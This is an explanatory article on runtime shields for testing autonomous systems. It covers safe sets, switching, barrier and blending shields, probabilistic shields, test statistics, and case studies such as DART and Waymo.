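# Using runtime shields to explore edge cases safely when testing autonomous systems

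## Why autonomous systems are tested behind a shield

A runtime shield is a safety layer between an autonomous system's decision-making software and the machine it controls. The shield checks each action just before the machine carries it out, and blocks, replaces or modifies any that would cause harm. Engineers also call this runtime assurance or a safety filter. Shields protect people and equipment in everyday service, and they also let testers put an unproven system into conditions they would otherwise have to avoid.

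Autonomous systems are tested behind a shield because of a circular problem that Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) call the "trust gap" in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. Engineers don't trust AI-driven systems enough to test them much, but they need more testing before they can trust them. In orbit, one bad command can end a mission or cause a collision that scatters debris, so an operator has good reason to refuse to fly a controller with no flight record, which prevents the controller from acquiring one.

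Hobbs and colleagues say that methods for proving a neural network's behaviour correct still work only for small problems over short stretches of time, so mathematical proof cannot yet replace testing. Traditional spacecraft testing is also of limited help, because it was developed for rule-based software and mostly checks that the code runs properly on the flight computer. The input is often a recording, so the controller's decisions have no effect on later inputs. To learn how a controller behaves, testers need runs in which its decisions change what happens next.

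### Why ordinary tests seldom reach an edge case

An edge case is a rare condition, or a rare combination of conditions, in which a system may fail. Combinations are harder to find because they are rarer than the individual conditions. For example, a delivery robot might fail only when the floor is wet and low sun shines into its camera. If each condition independently holds in one run out of a thousand, both hold in one run out of a million. Testers could recreate the combination deliberately only if they already suspected it. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, points out that robots work in surroundings so variable that testers struggle to derive such cases systematically, or even to specify correct behaviour.

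A long run of successes also proves less than one might expect. Suppose that each run fails with some unknown probability $p$ and that the runs are independent. The probability that $n$ runs all succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, set that probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

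For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Even this claim requires that the runs be independent, that nobody change the system during testing, and that the runs sample the conditions of real use in the right proportions, which 300 trips down the same dry corridor would not do. The same formula gives the number of runs needed to encounter a rare condition. For a 95% chance of encountering the wet floor and the low sun together at least once, the testers of the delivery robot need about three million ordinary runs.

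The best-known application is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, which calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety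 before release.

Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, has driven about as far as RAND's 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and its parent company's chief executive put its autonomous driving at more than 300 million miles in October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Yet Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. RAND's figure assumes no deaths and a system that stays the same, whereas Waymo's total pools many software releases. Waymo does have enough miles to assess more common events, and it reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. But it gathered all this evidence after removing the driver, and RAND asked what a developer could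 know beforehand.

Driving many miles does reveal edge cases, but they occur in public, and an event that is very rare per mile can still happen repeatedly to a large fleet. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped behind a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote human assistant, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The software had correctly stopped and sought help. The failure came from the software's uncertainty combined with the assistant's mistake, so a test of the driving software alone might well have missed it. The school district had reported several other illegal passes by Waymo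 cars that school year.

### What simulation offers, and where it runs out

In a simulator, testers can create rare conditions, such as a wet floor or low sun, instead of waiting for them. They can repeat a run exactly after every software change and crash the robot as often as they like. Chur and colleagues found that simulation was the most common subject among the papers they reviewed on test environments, because it is cheap, repeatable and physically harmless. Search programs can also use a fast simulator to find failures that no human tester would think to stage.

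A simulator is limited to what its builders put in. Chur and colleagues list friction, material deformation and sensor noise among the things that simulators reproduce badly. These matter more for edge cases than for routine behaviour, because a machine near its limits often has slipping tyres or incorrect sensor readings. A controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator may also have learned the simulator's errors.

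Developers therefore make their tests more realistic in stages. Before flying a neural network that pointed a small satellite, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, then ten with the real flight processor connected to a simulator, and eight that also included real spacecraft hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands and showed that the commands came too often for the spacecraft to settle between manoeuvres. When the team later reran the simulations with the flight's actual starting conditions, the results agreed closely with the flight. The largest discrepancies appeared while the satellite was settling after large turns.

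The number of runs falls from thousands to ten and then to eight as the tests become more realistic. Even if all eight hardware runs had been independent and free of failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 31% (from the exact equation, since the rule of three is only an approximation for larger $n$). Physical runs are too scarce to use on easy conditions. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the most valuable data lie near a system's operational limits, which is also where an unprotected test is most likely to destroy the machine.

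### The controller, the shield and the backup

The tested controller is the decision-making software being studied, and it may be a neural network that nobody can fully analyse. The backup controller is a simpler program that engineers trust. It only has to bring the machine reliably to a safe condition, such as by braking, climbing or holding position. The shield connects the two controllers in a loop.

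1. Sensors measure the state of the machine and its surroundings.
2. The tested controller outputs its next action.
3. The shield checks whether the machine could still avoid harm after taking that action.
4. If it could, the action passes through unchanged. If it could not, the shield substitutes an action from the backup controller, or alters the original action enough to make it safe.
5. The machine moves, and the loop starts again.

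An intervention occurs whenever step 4 changes the action. The check in step 3 has to predict whether the machine would break a limit, because the shield can't prevent a violation that has already happened.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the subject, opens with a case in which the controller was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio to no effect. An automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

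The rescue did not depend on knowing why the pilot had stopped flying. This independence makes shields attractive to testers, because engineers can verify the shield without understanding the controller behind it, and they need not repeat the work each time someone retrains the controller. A new algorithm can therefore go onto real hardware much earlier. According to the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, however, the shield's guarantee comes from a model of the machine and lapses where the real machine departs too far from that model, so engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

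### What a shield is not

Other safety devices do neighbouring jobs. Take a warehouse robot that turns towards a loaded rack at too high a speed:

| Device | What it does | The robot and the run |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Detects the danger and raises an alarm or writes a log entry | The robot hits the rack unless somebody reacts |
| Emergency stop | Cuts the power | The rack survives, and the run is over |
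| Sandbox | Limits where effects can reach, for example with a fence around the test hall | The robot may hit the rack, but nobody outside the fence is at risk |
| Simulator | Replaces the world with a computer model | The collision happens only in software |
| Shield | Changes the dangerous action | The robot slows or swerves, and the run goes on |

The last column matters most to a tester. An emergency stop protects the rack as well as a shield does, but it ends the run early. Hobbs and colleagues, who call a monitor a "watchdog" and a shield a "guardrail", consider the ability to continue the run the guardrail's main advantage in testing. Time in orbit is short, and correcting the controller uses it better than ending the test.

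The same equipment can fall into different categories in different tests, because the categories describe what a device does in a particular test. In Have Raider, an earlier flight test, the aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system that only recorded when it would have acted, while a human safety pilot protected the aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this use of a shield as a monitor with its own plan for testing a neural network flying in formation, in which the shield would intervene. The plan also includes a pilot who could take over at any time and safety trips, which are switches that disengage the experimental software altogether when the aircraft nears a set limit. A safety trip works much like an emergency stop for the network, although the aircraft keeps flying.

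### Training, testing and deployment

Developers use shields at three points in a system's life, with a different purpose each time. During training, a learning controller tries actions to find which ones earn a reward, and a shield limits it to safe ones. Hobbs and colleagues note in their tutorial that researchers who work on such training often call the safety layer a "shield". During deployment, the shield protects the public, and customers receive the controller and shield together. If the combination is safe, it may not matter much to a passenger which of the two makes it so.

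A shielded test observes the controller and the shield together, so it can be hard to tell what the result shows about each. Road testers face a similar problem with safety drivers. When a safety driver grabs the wheel, as Kalra and Paddock describe, the developer has to work out afterwards what the car would have done without the driver, and whether it would have crashed.

Suppose a shielded robot completes 300 independent runs without harm, and the shield intervenes in 30 of them. By the rule of three, the robot with its shield causes harm in fewer than about 1% of such runs. The results are much less informative about the controller alone. It would have completed the other 270 runs safely without the shield, but anywhere from none to all of the 30 runs with interventions could have ended in accidents, depending on how many interventions were necessary. There is also little evidence about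 the shield, because it acted in only 30 runs, and those where no harm would have occurred anyway don't show whether it can prevent an accident.

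## How a shield decides when to intervene

How many of those 30 interventions were necessary depends partly on how early the shield is set to act. It has to act before the machine breaks a limit, but if it acts at the first sign of danger, the test never reaches the conditions the testers want to study. The shield therefore needs an exact boundary between the states from which the machine can still avoid breaking a limit and the states from which it cannot.

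### Permitted states and safe states

A state is a list of numbers describing the machine and its surroundings at one instant, such as a robot's speed and its distance from a wall. Engineers write each safety rule as a function $\varphi(x)$ that is zero or positive when the state $x$ obeys the rule. For the robot, $\varphi$ can simply be the distance to the wall. The permitted states are those that obey every rule:

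$$C = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every rule } i\}.$$

The safe set $S$ contains the states in $C$ from which some available sequence of actions keeps the machine in $C$ from then on. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is permitted because it has not hit anything, but it is not safe because no driver could stop in time. Two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart can also be in a permitted but unsafe state if they are slightly more than 30 metres apart and closing too fast to turn away.

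A shield has to guard $S$ because from any state in $S$, at least one action leads to another state in $S$. A shield that never lets the machine leave $S$ therefore always has a safe action available. In a state that is permitted but not safe, a violation will follow whatever the shield commands. A shield that guarded only $C$ would often intervene only after the machine had reached such a state.

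### A robot driving at a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², and each command takes 0.2 seconds to have an effect. The robot travels 2 m during the delay, then needs another 10 m to stop, since the braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The shield must therefore command the brakes by the time the wall is 12 m away. If it waits until 11 m, only 9 m remain when the brakes engage, and the robot hits the wall at $\sqrt{100 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 9} \approx 3.2$ m/s. At this speed, positions closer than 12 m are permitted but unsafe, because braking can no longer prevent a collision.

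For a speed $v$, a reaction time $\tau$ and a maximum deceleration $a$, the robot needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Subtracting this from the actual distance $d$ gives the robot's margin in metres:

$$h(d, v) = d - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

While the robot moves towards the wall, it is in the safe set exactly when $h \ge 0$. The clearance it needs to be in that set rises from 3.5 m at 5 m/s to 44 m at 20 m/s, so a fixed keep-out distance would be too small for a fast robot or needlessly large for a slow one.

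Real shields check the state at intervals. With ten checks a second, the robot covers a metre between checks, so a shield that looked only at the current state might classify the robot as safe at 12.5 m and then find it too close to stop at 11.5 m. The shield therefore has to predict where the requested action would lead. Suppose the robot is 13.5 m from the wall. If the controller requests constant speed until the next check, the robot needs 13 m to stop: 1 m at constant speed, 2 m for the delay and 10 m to brake. The shield allows this action. If the controller instead requests acceleration at 5 m/s², the robot reaches 10.5 m/s and needs slightly more than 14 m, so the shield blocks the action even though the robot is in the same state.

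### Three ways to find the safe set

**An explicit formula.** The robot's margin $h$ is a formula for its safe set. Engineers derive such a formula before the test, so the shield only has to evaluate it, which takes almost no computing power. Hobbs and colleagues note that for machines with many interacting variables, the known methods of finding a formula often become intractable or yield a set much smaller than the true safe set. A shield that uses this smaller set is still safe, but it intervenes earlier than necessary.

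**A simulation of the backup controller.** The shield can also test one state at a time while the machine runs. For this it needs a small backup set, in which the machine can remain safely for as long as necessary. A robot can stand still, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. At each check the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the state to which the requested action would lead.
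2. It simulates the backup controller from that state for a fixed time $T$.
3. It passes the action if the simulated machine obeys every rule throughout and ends in the backup set. Otherwise it intervenes.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, condense this test into a single number. If $x_t$ is the simulated state after time $t$, and $h_b$ is zero or positive inside the backup set, then the margin is

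$$h(x) = \min\Big\{\,h_b(x_T),\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} \varphi(x_t)\Big\}.$$

It is negative if the simulated machine breaks a rule at any time or fails to reach the backup set by the end.

The simulated robot must be at a standstill when the simulation ends, because a robot that has not yet hit anything may still be moving too fast to stop in time. Suppose the robot is 10 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and the shield simulates only one second of braking. At the end of that second the simulated robot has covered 8.4 m without touching anything, but it is still moving at 6 m/s and would hit the wall about 0.3 seconds later.

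Simulating one escape path is usually far easier than describing every safe state, and if an obstacle moves, the shield only has to update the simulation. However, prediction errors grow with the length of the path, and the computer checks the path only at separate instants, so it could miss a brief violation between them. The method also recognises a state as safe only if this particular backup controller can save the machine. A robot 8 m from the wall might be able to swerve around it, but a shield whose backup can only brake would treat the state as unsafe. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the backup does not have to produce a new escape path every time. If it fails, the machine can follow the last path that passed the check.

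The F-16's ground collision avoidance system works this way, with a single escape manoeuvre. To decide how late it should act, its developers drew on a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have reacted before an automatic recovery that began with less time than this to spare, so the recovery would not be a nuisance.

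**A safety game.** The methods above become harder to apply when something else acts on the machine, such as wind or another vehicle. A safety game treats these influences as an opponent trying to cause an accident. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a drone that delivers a package across a grid with numbered columns and lettered rows. In the part of the grid the paper works through, the drone can move one cell north or east, but wind from the southwest may carry it northeast instead. A building occupies cells 5A and 5B.

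Consider a drone in cell 4A, directly west of the building. If it moves north, it reaches 4B in calm air, but a gust carries it into 5B. If it moves east, it hits the building with or without a gust. Cell 4A is empty, and so permitted, but the wind can force a crash from there. To find all such cells, an algorithm works backwards from the crashes:

1. It marks every unsafe cell, here 5A and 5B.
2. It looks for cells where each of the drone's moves could end in a marked cell if the wind blew the wrong way, and marks these as dangerous.
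3. It repeats the second step until it finds no new cells.

The first pass marks the cells from which the wind can force a crash in one move, including 4A. The next pass marks those from which it can do so in two moves, and so on. The unmarked cells form the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. From each safe cell, the shield permits only moves that lead to another safe cell whatever the wind does. The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the game, but the game can be enormous. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more.

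A game can also handle rules that extend over time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. Its inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, to limit wear, must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The shield also has to track how long ago the valve last moved, since the level alone does not determine which actions are safe.

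### Accepting a small risk

A safety game treats an unlikely gust of wind the same as a common one. This makes its guarantee absolute, but sometimes leaves the machine with no safe action. For example, a drone cannot rule out every collision if nearby aircraft behave erratically enough.

A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the machine could afterwards keep its risk of an accident at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$ for the next $n$ steps. To calculate this, let $r_n(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of an accident within $n$ steps from state $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is already an accident. Otherwise $r_0(s) = 0$, and

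$$r_n(s) = \min_{\text{actions } a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, r_{n-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The computer starts with $n = 1$ and works upwards.

Suppose a gust diverts the drone on one move in 20. In cell 4A, moving east still always causes a crash. Moving north carries a risk of $0.05 + 0.95\,r_{n-1}(4B)$, which is at least 5%. With $\varepsilon = 3\%$, neither move is acceptable, so the shield tries to keep the drone out of 4A. If the drone enters it anyway, the shield needs a fallback, such as landing or choosing the least dangerous move.

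Könighofer and colleagues tried several thresholds on a larger grid. The wind also had a 5% chance of displacing the drone, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of zero, it flew around them.

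A shield must limit how many steps it looks ahead because even a very rare accident becomes almost certain if the machine runs for long enough, so nearly every action would look unacceptable over an unlimited period. But a shield that looks only a few steps ahead can miss a trap that develops slowly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) tested shields on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase a player who collects dots in a maze. With one ghost in a small maze, a shield looking ten steps ahead raised the learning program's win rate from 4% to 84%. With four ghosts in a large maze, the program never won, with or without the shield. The shield often saved the player from immediate capture, but ten steps were too few to stop the ghosts from gradually surrounding it.

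Small risks can also add up despite the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues describe a machine that has two actions at each of four steps. One action is harmless, and the other has a 10% chance of causing an accident. The goal is to keep the total risk at or below 10%. At every step, the machine could take the risky action once and choose the harmless one from then on, so the shield permits the risky action. A controller that takes it all four times has an accident with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, because the threshold limits only the risk that is unavoidable after each action, not the risk of the whole run. A shield could prevent this by tracking past risks, but such shields are harder to compute and would penalise the machine for dangers it had already survived.

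Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold instead. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available and permits it if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk of the action} \le \text{risk of the safest action},$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the machine never runs out of permitted actions, as it can with a fixed threshold. However, the rule sets no ceiling. If the safest action has a 30% risk, the shield also permits one with a 60% risk.

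Jansen and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by removing details that did not affect safety, such as which dots are left, since these have no bearing on whether a ghost catches the player. For one maze, this reduced the number of states from about $10^{50}$ to about $10^{12}$. They also limited the horizon, which let them split the remaining problem into smaller parts.

### Switching, correcting and blending

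Once a shield finds an action unacceptable, it has to put something in its place. The simplest method is to switch to the backup controller. If $u_{\text{des}}$ is the action that the tested controller requests and $u_b$ is the backup's action, the shield outputs

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } u_{\text{des}} \text{ leads to a state in } S,\\ u_b & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

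Engineers call this design Simplex. It is easy to understand and verify, but it switches control abruptly. If the shield returns control as soon as the danger recedes, the robot may alternate rapidly between full throttle and full braking, which wears out the hardware. A latched shield avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a release condition holds. The F-16 system, for example, continues its recovery until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. In testing, latching makes each intervention replace a longer stretch of the tested controller's behaviour.

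A barrier shield makes the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe. It limits how quickly the margin $h$ may shrink, and the limit becomes stricter as the margin gets smaller. At each instant, the shield solves the problem

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x, u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. At the boundary, where $h = 0$, the constraint becomes $\dot h \ge 0$, so the margin cannot fall.

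For the robot, let $u$ be its acceleration, with negative values for braking, and let $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$. Once a command takes effect, the gap to the wall shrinks at the rate $v$, while the braking distance grows at the rate $vu/a$. This gives $\dot h = -v - vu/a$, and the constraint becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the shield allows full acceleration at 32 m from the wall, allows no acceleration at 22 m, and requires full braking at 12 m. A larger $\gamma$ makes it act later and more sharply. This robot has only one command for the shield to correct, but on a machine that steers and brakes at the same time, the shield might change both commands slightly. Engineers must show that the machine is always physically able to satisfy the constraint, which is the hard part of the design. A barrier shield with an explicit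 safe set does not need a backup controller.

When the shield finds the safe set by simulation, calculating $\dot h$ becomes expensive, because the shield has to work out how a small change in the present state would alter the whole simulated path. Singletary and colleagues avoid the calculation by blending the two controllers:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\, u_b, \qquad \lambda(h) = e^{-\beta \max(0,\, h)}.$$

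The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the margin is large, so the tested controller has nearly full control. It rises to 1 at the boundary, where only the backup controls the machine, and the positive number $\beta$ determines how late the shift occurs. Since the backup alone can keep the machine in the safe set from the boundary, the machine never leaves the set under the blended command. An early version stopped a small drone from more than 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence, and the team has since flown the method on a modified F-16.

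The three methods behave quite differently when the tested controller requests full acceleration towards the wall. The table gives the command that each would issue at 10 m/s, with $\gamma = 1$ per second, $\beta = 0.5$ per metre and ten checks a second for the switching shield:

| Distance to the wall | Switching | Barrier | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m | +5.0 m/s² | +5.0 m/s² | +5.0 m/s² |
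| 22 m | +5.0 m/s² | 0.0 m/s² | +4.9 m/s² |
| 16 m | +5.0 m/s² | −3.0 m/s² | +3.6 m/s² |
| 13 m | −5.0 m/s² | −4.5 m/s² | −1.1 m/s² |
| 12 m | −5.0 m/s² | −5.0 m/s² | −5.0 m/s² |

The switching shield leaves the controller's commands unchanged for longest, so it shows most clearly what the controller does near the wall. The barrier shield intervenes more gently but starts to alter commands much further from the wall. With blending, $\lambda$ never reaches zero, so the shield changes almost every command at least slightly. To count interventions, testers have to choose a value of $\lambda$ below which they ignore the change.

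### Shielding before or after the controller's choice

The shields described so far are post-shields, which check each action after the controller chooses it. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions first, and the controller chooses from what is left. In a safe cell of the drone's grid, a pre-shield might offer only "north", whereas a post-shield would let the controller choose "east" and then replace it with "north".

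Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced both arrangements for learning controllers, point out that a post-shield works with a controller whose behaviour no longer changes. The controller needs no information about the shield. A pre-shield requires a controller that can accept a restricted list of actions, and some common learning algorithms have versions that can.

The difference also affects what a tester can record. A post-shield receives the controller's original choice, so an engineer can log it next to the replacement. With a pre-shield, the controller can choose only safe actions, so the log may show nothing unusual even when the controller would otherwise have made a fatal choice. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a variant of the post-shield in which the controller submits a ranking of actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. A tester could then see how far down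 the ranking the first safe action was.

### Where these methods came from

Simplex began as a way to try out new software on equipment that was already running. It lets the new program run the plant while an older, reliable one stands by to take over. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose line manager refused to install a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. Running several copies of the software and letting them vote did not help, because the old copies would outvote an upgraded minority, while a bug in an upgraded majority would bring down the whole system. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied Simplex to a process for making semiconductors.

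The word "shield" comes from research on computer hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for protecting designs that are too complex to verify. The method constructs a shield automatically from a short list of critical rules by solving a safety game. One example is a traffic-light controller that must never show green to both roads at a crossing. The shield depends only on the rules, however complicated the rest of the controller is. It has to enforce them while changing the controller's output as little as possible, so it can't simply show red to everyone.

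Bloem and colleagues also wanted the shield to return control quickly, so they limited each correction to a fixed number of steps, $k$. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2016) found that no such limit exists for some machines. In their example, a shield makes a drone leave a restricted zone, but the drone's planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone were still there, so the shield can end up correcting it indefinitely. Their admissible shield guarantees a prompt return of control where that is possible. Otherwise, it chooses the correction that could end soonest if the planner's next commands happen to help. For example, the planner might tell the drone to wait where the planner expects it to be. This suits a test better than giving up on returning control, because the tested controller may still regain it during the same run.

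### What every guarantee assumes

For all these methods, a guarantee of absolute safety means that the machine never enters a forbidden state, provided that it starts in the safe set and that it and its surroundings behave only in ways the shield's model allows. A probabilistic shield also relies on the probabilities in its model. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) notes that mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour in general depend on a model in the same way.

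The safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues makes this assumption explicit. The shield wins any run in which the surroundings do something the model rules out, whatever happens next. Their water-tank shield assumes that no more than 2 litres flow in per second. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow even though the proof was valid. The robot's 12 m threshold also assumes that its brakes achieve 5 m/s². On a wet floor that allowed only 4 m/s², the robot would need 14.5 m, but the shield would still intervene only at 12 m.

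## How far a shield bounds the risk of a test

The wet floor defeats the shield through one wrong number in its model, the strength of the brakes. A tester who says "this test is safe because it is shielded" depends on more than the model. The claim has five premises:

1. The shield's rules forbid every state that would cause harm.
2. The shield's model predicts the machine and its surroundings accurately enough.
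3. The shield receives the current state correctly and in time.
4. The backup controller, or the corrected action, works from the state in which it takes over.
5. The shield does not fail together with the tested controller.

All five have to hold at once. A mathematical proof about a shield usually establishes the fourth within the model and assumes the others.

### How each premise can fail

A shield's rules may leave out a hazard. In Have Leash, the planned formation flight in which a neural network would control the wingman, the shield would keep the wingman a minimum distance from the piloted lead aircraft and inside the test range. In their hazard analysis, Hobbs and colleagues also consider jet wash, the disturbed air behind the lead. A wingman that crosses it quickly may come to no harm, but one that stays in it can lose control. This could happen at a permitted distance from the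 lead and well inside the range, and the shield would not intervene because it has no rule against staying in jet wash.

A wrong model, wrong sensing and a shared fault all contributed to the collision of NASA's DART spacecraft with the satellite MUBLCOM in April 2005. DART was supposed to approach the satellite and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground, according to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*. Its navigation receiver had a velocity error that the builder knew about and never corrected. SpaceWar's *Lots Of Little Errors Caused DART Spacecraft Mishap* reports that the simulation used before launch assumed the receiver measured velocity perfectly, and that the flight software inherited this assumption.

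DART then missed a waypoint and never fully switched to the sensor that would have measured its distance to the satellite. Its software calculated that it was backing away when it was closing in. The collision-avoidance system was in working order and triggered 83 seconds before the impact, according to Satellite Today (2006). But it used the same navigation data as the guidance system, so it had the wrong distance to the satellite and could not steer clear. Ground crews could not step in because DART could not receive commands. The collision was minor.

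Correct data can also arrive too late. The robot from the earlier example covers a metre in a tenth of a second, so a distance reading that old is a metre too long. The shield would brake at 11 m instead of 12 m, too late to prevent a collision.

The backup may be wrong for the situation. Many backups stop the machine, but a legged robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use machine learning. Cutting the power to a robot arm may make it drop its load. A barrier shield also needs another response ready in case no command satisfies its constraint.

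### How often the shield has to act

Even a shield that rarely fails can let through a lot of harm if testers rely on it often enough. A demand is an occasion on which harm would follow unless the shield acted correctly. The rate of harm is

$$\text{harms per hour} = \text{demands per hour} \times P(\text{shield fails on a demand}).$$

Suppose a shield fails on one demand in 1,000. In ordinary service, a demand might arise once in 100 hours, so the machine would cause harm about once in 100,000 hours, or 11 years of continuous running. Testers looking for edge cases might provoke 20 demands an hour. With the same shield, they should expect harm about once in 50 hours, which is 2,000 times as often.

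The number of demands therefore measures a test's exposure better than the number of hours. At this rate, a 40-hour test campaign contains 800 demands, and the probability of at least one accident is $1 - 0.999^{800}$, or about 55%. The shield still prevents nearly all the accidents that would otherwise have happened, but nobody would have run such a campaign without it.

For comparison, commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour, as Hobbs and colleagues explain in their tutorial. To reach that level at 20 demands an hour, a shield could fail no more than once in 20 billion demands on average.

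The figure of one in 1,000 also needs evidence. By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 demands without a failure to support it with 95% confidence. In ordinary service, at one demand per 100 hours, this would take 300,000 hours. At 20 demands an hour it would take only 150 hours, but if the shield does fail once in 1,000 demands, the testers should expect three accidents in that time. They would do better to collect most of these demands where a failure does no damage, such as in a simulator, although the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy. Even if all 30 interventions in the earlier example had been demands, they would show only that the shield fails on fewer than about one demand in ten.

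The 3,000 demands must also be independent and resemble the demands that the shield will later face. A shield with the wrong braking figure may fail on nearly every demand on a wet floor, and no number of successes on a dry floor would reveal this. Testers looking for edge cases tend to seek unfamiliar conditions, where the shield's model is least reliable. The shield may therefore have to act more often and be more likely to fail when it does, which raises both factors in the equation.

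### Why a second safeguard may add little

Test teams usually respond by adding more safeguards. If a second one also fails on one demand in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. At 20 demands an hour, harm would then occur about once every 50,000 hours.

That result depends mainly on the assumption that the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of the shield's failures come from a fault that also disables the second safeguard. Both then fail on about one demand in 20,000, and harm occurs about once in 1,000 hours. Making the second safeguard more reliable would hardly help, because shared faults, which engineers call common-cause failures, now account for about 98% of the remaining risk.

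Such a fault can also affect the shield as well as the controller it is supposed to restrain. Gao and colleagues list scheduling, memory, power and state estimation as shared resources whose failure can disable both. For example, if a neural network and a shield run on the same computer, the network may use so much of the processor or memory that the shield's check comes too late. Designers can reserve part of the memory bandwidth for the shield or run the shield on a separate computer. The two computers may still share a power supply, though, and a drop in voltage can corrupt the calculations on both.

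For the same reason, Gao and colleagues recommend a ranked list of fallbacks, so that the machine can use one that does not rely on the failed part. A robot might first correct its command, then slow down under control, then apply brakes on an isolated circuit, and cut the power only if that is safe. They also argue that engineers should test safeguards together as well as individually, since testing each one alone can miss a shared fault.

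Formally verified safety software can still miss an obstacle if its input is wrong. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a separate safety program for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The program has to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 cm, and they verified its decisions with a tool that explores every possible execution. But the program gets its distances from the same laser scans as the navigation software, after other software has flattened them from three dimensions to two. If that software drops an obstacle, the robot may plan a path straight through it, and the safety program will not stop the robot.

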